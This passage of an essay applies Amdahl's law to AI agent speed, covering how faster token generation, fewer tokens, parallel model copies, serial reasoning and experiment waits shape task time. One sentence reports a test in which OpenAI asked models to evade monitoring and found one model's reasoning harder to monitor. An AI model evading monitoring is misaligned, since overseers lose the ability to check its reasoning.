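The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the time allows. If token generation takes a share g of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole task speeds up by

1 / ((1 − g) + g / k).

Even with infinitely fast generation, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − g). This table applies the formula to the measured shares, for a model that becomes 14 times as fast. It counts all of the model's time as generation, so its figures are slightly too high:

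| Work | Source | Model's share of the time | Speed-up with a model 14 times as fast | Limit with an infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Yuan and colleagues | 98% | 11.1 | 50 |
| Questions that need web research | Yuan and colleagues | 71% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Coding | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 61% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Coding, including start-up | *AgentCgroup* | 45% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
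| Operating a desktop computer | Chang and colleagues | under 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Machine learning research | Chang and colleagues | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On July 31, 2026, Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in standard and Ultrafast modes on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Both runs used Codex with the same reasoning setting. Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 14 times as fast, but Cerebras reports that the tasks finished 5.6 times as fast, with no loss of quality.

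If Ultrafast mode generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, the 5.6-fold speedup of the tasks implies that generation took about 88 percent of the time in standard mode, because 1 / (0.115 + 0.885 / 14) is 5.6. Everything else would then have taken nearly two thirds of the time in the Ultrafast run, and even infinitely fast generation would speed up the tasks by at most about 8.7 times. But 14 is the maximum, and the average was probably lower. If it was 10, generation took about 91 percent of the time in standard mode, and the limit rises to about 11.5 times.

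Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the test itself. The 88 percent estimate is at least plausible, since it is within the range that Yuan and colleagues measured independently, though with other models and tasks.

A second Cerebras test is weaker evidence about the effect of speed than the GDPval test, which changed only the speed. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. But the two models may write different amounts of text for the same question, and they ran in different agent programs, Codex and Claude Code, which may call tools in different ways. Er gives Sol's token speed as 11 times that of Fable 5, so other differences must have reduced Sol's advantage.

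### Speeding up the rest

The time a task spends outside token generation can also shrink, because engineers work on whatever has become the slowest part. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 wrote about 65 tokens per second, slow enough to hide delays in the software that handles each request. Those delays became the bottleneck when the company aimed for 1,000 tokens per second with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras chips.

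A request that writes 500 tokens and has half a second of other delay takes 8.2 seconds at 65 tokens per second and 1 second at 1,000, so writing tokens 15 times as fast makes the request only 8 times as fast. Halving the delay would save 3 percent of the total time at the lower speed and 25 percent at the higher one.

Yu and Nathan found that OpenAI's servers reprocessed the entire conversation for every request, even when little of it had changed. Their team kept the connection open between requests and stored the earlier results in memory, so the servers processed only what was new. Customers who tried the new version reported that their agents worked up to 40 percent faster.

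Developers can also let OpenAI's newer models continue reasoning or call other tools while one tool is still running, according to the company's *Using GPT-6*. This helps only if the agent has work that does not depend on the missing result. Providers can avoid some tool calls by storing answers. In a commercial search application that Chang and colleagues examined, 67 percent of searches were for queries that occurred more than once, so stored answers could have replaced many of them.

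AI can do some of this engineering too. OpenAI says its staff used GPT-6 Astra to find out why Codex sessions were slow in a test environment. The cause was the way a program reserved memory, and changing it made each step 25 times as fast.

The longest wait in a task is often for a person to respond. Chang and colleagues analysed nearly 179,000 sessions from one day of commercial use and found that agents were often idle for minutes or hours between steps. If a user takes ten minutes to approve a plan, it hardly matters whether the agent wrote it in twenty seconds or two. OpenAI has therefore changed Codex so that GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer.

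### Fewer tokens for the same task

Writing time is n / r, so halving the number of tokens saves as much time as doubling the speed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored higher. APIYI, which resells access to models, puts the reduction at roughly 70 percent and attributes the figure to OpenAI, but in its documentation OpenAI says only that Astra uses "substantially fewer output tokens" in several evaluations.

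If Astra uses 70 percent fewer tokens than Sol, then at 300 tokens per second it would finish writing as soon as Sol at 1,000. With the measured reduction to a third as many tokens, Astra at 300 tokens per second would match Sol at 900. On such tasks, Astra in Ultrafast mode on GPUs should therefore finish writing sooner than Sol on Cerebras wafers at 750 tokens per second, even though it generates tokens less than half as fast. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 52 tokens per second in standard mode, which is equivalent to Sol at about 156.

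A model that takes fewer steps also spends less time on tools and request delays. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scores higher than Sol, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75. The two models generate tokens at nearly the same speed in standard mode, so most of the time saved probably comes from using fewer tokens and steps.

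Taking fewer steps can also make the work worse. In Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, but Astra's rating was about 45 points lower. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap that size means Astra would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons with Sol. Shorter reasoning also gives people less text to check. When OpenAI asked the models to evade monitoring, it found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which it thinks is partly because Astra can solve problems in fewer written steps.

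Cutting tokens from each step can make the whole task longer. When Yuan and colleagues turned off reasoning in Google's Gemma 4 31B on data analytics tasks, the average number of steps rose from 18 to 109. The model repeatedly tried and failed to edit files, and one run took 786 steps. The time a task takes depends more on its total tokens and steps than on the length of any single answer.

### Many slower copies or one fast stream

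Instead of making one stream faster, a provider can run several copies of the model on the same task. The simplest way is to let them all try independently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, running 22 in parallel gives a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds, in about the time of one attempt. But someone has to recognise the correct attempt, which is easy when a program can run tests or check a proof, and much harder for a business plan.

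Real attempts are also not independent, because copies of a model tend to fail on the same tasks. OpenAI reports results for one and four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96 percent. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. Extra attempts helped both models, but four attempts by the weaker model solved fewer tasks than one attempt by the stronger model.

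When no program can check a model's answers, developers can take a majority vote among them. Liu and colleagues cite measurements by Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave a model the same total number of tokens for one long chain of reasoning as for a vote among several shorter ones. The long chain scored higher on four sets of math problems, ranging from school competitions to olympiads. On graduate-level science questions, another team found that voting stopped helping after a point, while longer reasoning kept helping until the model ran out of context.

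Copies can also divide a task among themselves. OpenAI trained Astra to hand parts of its work to other agents that run in parallel, but warns in its documentation that the model may do this less often than users want. *DynAMO* (2026) describes a system in which several agents share an industrial workflow. Running them in parallel shortened the total time because their reasoning overlapped, but each agent took as long on its own part as before.

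Amdahl's law gives the gain. If a share f of the work can be divided evenly among N copies, they finish

1 / ((1 − f) + f / N)

times as fast as one. To match a single stream that is 14 times as fast, at least 93 percent of the work must be divisible, however many copies take part.

At OpenAI's prices, one GPT-6 Astra stream in Ultrafast mode costs as much per hour as 36 standard streams and writes six times as fast as one of them. The 36 streams finish a task sooner only if more than 86 percent of the work can be divided among them. They finish first when searching many files, because well over 86 percent of that work can be divided. The fast stream finishes first when debugging code in which each repair reveals the next fault, since far less of the work can be divided.

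The formula leaves out the time copies need to explain the task to each other and combine their results. It also assumes that they all finish together, but an agent that needs every result has to wait for the slowest copy. *SPORK* found that a tool call in web research has a 5 percent chance of taking 70 seconds or more. If twenty copies each make one such call, the chance that at least one call takes that long is 64 percent. In Yuan and colleagues' web research tasks, handing part of the work to another agent took between 5 and 15 minutes on average, longer than most other tool calls.

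### Steps that cannot be divided

Some problems have hardly any parts that copies of a model could work on at the same time, so the model has to write out its reasoning step by step. Making the network wider is a poor substitute, because a shallower network may need exponentially more width to do the same computation, as Liu and colleagues explain. They also cite an experiment in which a network with 8 narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers that were 16 times as wide.

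Even school mathematics has this structure. A word problem can be drawn as a graph in which each quantity depends on others, and the solver has to calculate them in order. In general, evaluating such a graph is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps, so if any of those problems are inherently serial, this one is. But if a word problem asks for the total of ten separate bills, ten copies of the model could each calculate one bill.

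Diffusion models fill in a whole block of text over several passes. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, extra passes over the same output do not let such a model solve inherently serial problems, because the result converges after a limited amount of computation. The theorem may not apply to models trained differently, and models such as DiffusionGemma still write one block after another. Even so, the theorem suggests that 20 tokens from one pass can contain fewer steps of reasoning than 20 tokens from 20 passes.

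Faster tokens also help when many copies of a model work together. A thousand copies can explore a thousand ideas, compare their results and use the best ones for the next round. Adding copies lets them explore more ideas in each round, and they can complete more rounds in the same time if each copy runs faster.

### Research that waits for experiments

An infinitely fast model would shorten the work by only a tenth for the machine learning agent that spent 90 percent of its time waiting for experiments. That agent worked on problems from machine learning competitions, where each attempt involves training a model. OpenAI's staff used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, but OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode lets them go through several rounds in one working day. It doesn't say how long the experiments take. If each round needs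 eight hours of computing, faster tokens can't fit several into a working day, so the gain must come from shorter experiments or from those in which the AI model does much of the work.

The scenario *AI 2027* estimates that the many copies of Agent-3 work 30 times as fast as the best programmers, but that the company as a whole develops better AI methods only about 4 times as fast as it would without AI. Amdahl's law gives this result if 78 percent of the work becomes 30 times as fast and the rest does not change. The scenario attributes the smaller speedup to bottlenecks other than programming and to diminishing returns from extra programmers.

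Six months later in the scenario, Agent-4 thinks 50 times as fast as people, and progress is also about 50 times as fast, even though the company is short of computing power for experiments. Thinking speed has less than doubled since Agent-3, so it cannot explain most of the jump in progress. The scenario makes Agent-4 a much better researcher, which would let it learn more from each experiment. These figures are forecasts, and nobody has measured such a speed-up in a real company.

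The argument from Amdahl's law assumes that a fast thinker does the same work as a slow one. The main reply is that a fast thinker could use the time it saves to choose better experiments. Take a project of 20 rounds, each with one day of thinking and four days of experiments, which lasts 100 days. If thinking becomes 14 times as fast and nothing else changes, the project still lasts 81 days. But if the AI keeps thinking for the full day, it gets the equivalent of two weeks of thought per round. The project would take 50 days if that extra thought halved the number of rounds needed.

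Extra thought could save many rounds of experiments in a field where most experiments fail because of avoidable mistakes or answer a question that someone has already settled. It may save none if the researchers already know what they want to measure and only lack the data.

A fast thinker could also replace some experiments with simulations, as one participant in the discussion of Erdil's 2024 post expected. But simulations also take time. Liu and colleagues list the motion of many interacting particles among problems that are inherently serial in the general case. Colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so a method that could always skip ahead to their final positions could also skip the steps of any other program. Faster tokens do not speed up the simulation, although an AI may find a good enough approximation that takes far fewer steps. Someone also has to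 check the simulation against the real world, which requires experiments.

Faster thinking shortens a task most when the AI spends little time waiting for outside results. In mathematics, an AI can work for hours without waiting for anything except its own tokens and a program that checks the proof. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous limit of 240. Software development benefits nearly as much because many tests finish within seconds, though building and testing a large program can take much longer. OpenAI also recommends its Ultrafast mode for finding the cause of a computer failure, where each check is quick and every minute of the outage costs money.

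Experiments in AI research are computations, so more chips can shorten some of them, but the models that plan the experiments need those chips too. Hardware development is slower. Taalas still needs two months to prepare each new chip, no matter how quickly an AI designs it.

Researchers in biology and medicine often have to wait for living things. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, a laboratory can do at most 52 such experiments in a row each year. It can run hundreds of them at the same time, and a faster AI can plan them more carefully and analyse the results within minutes. But a trial that tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign in the patients that reliably predicts the result.
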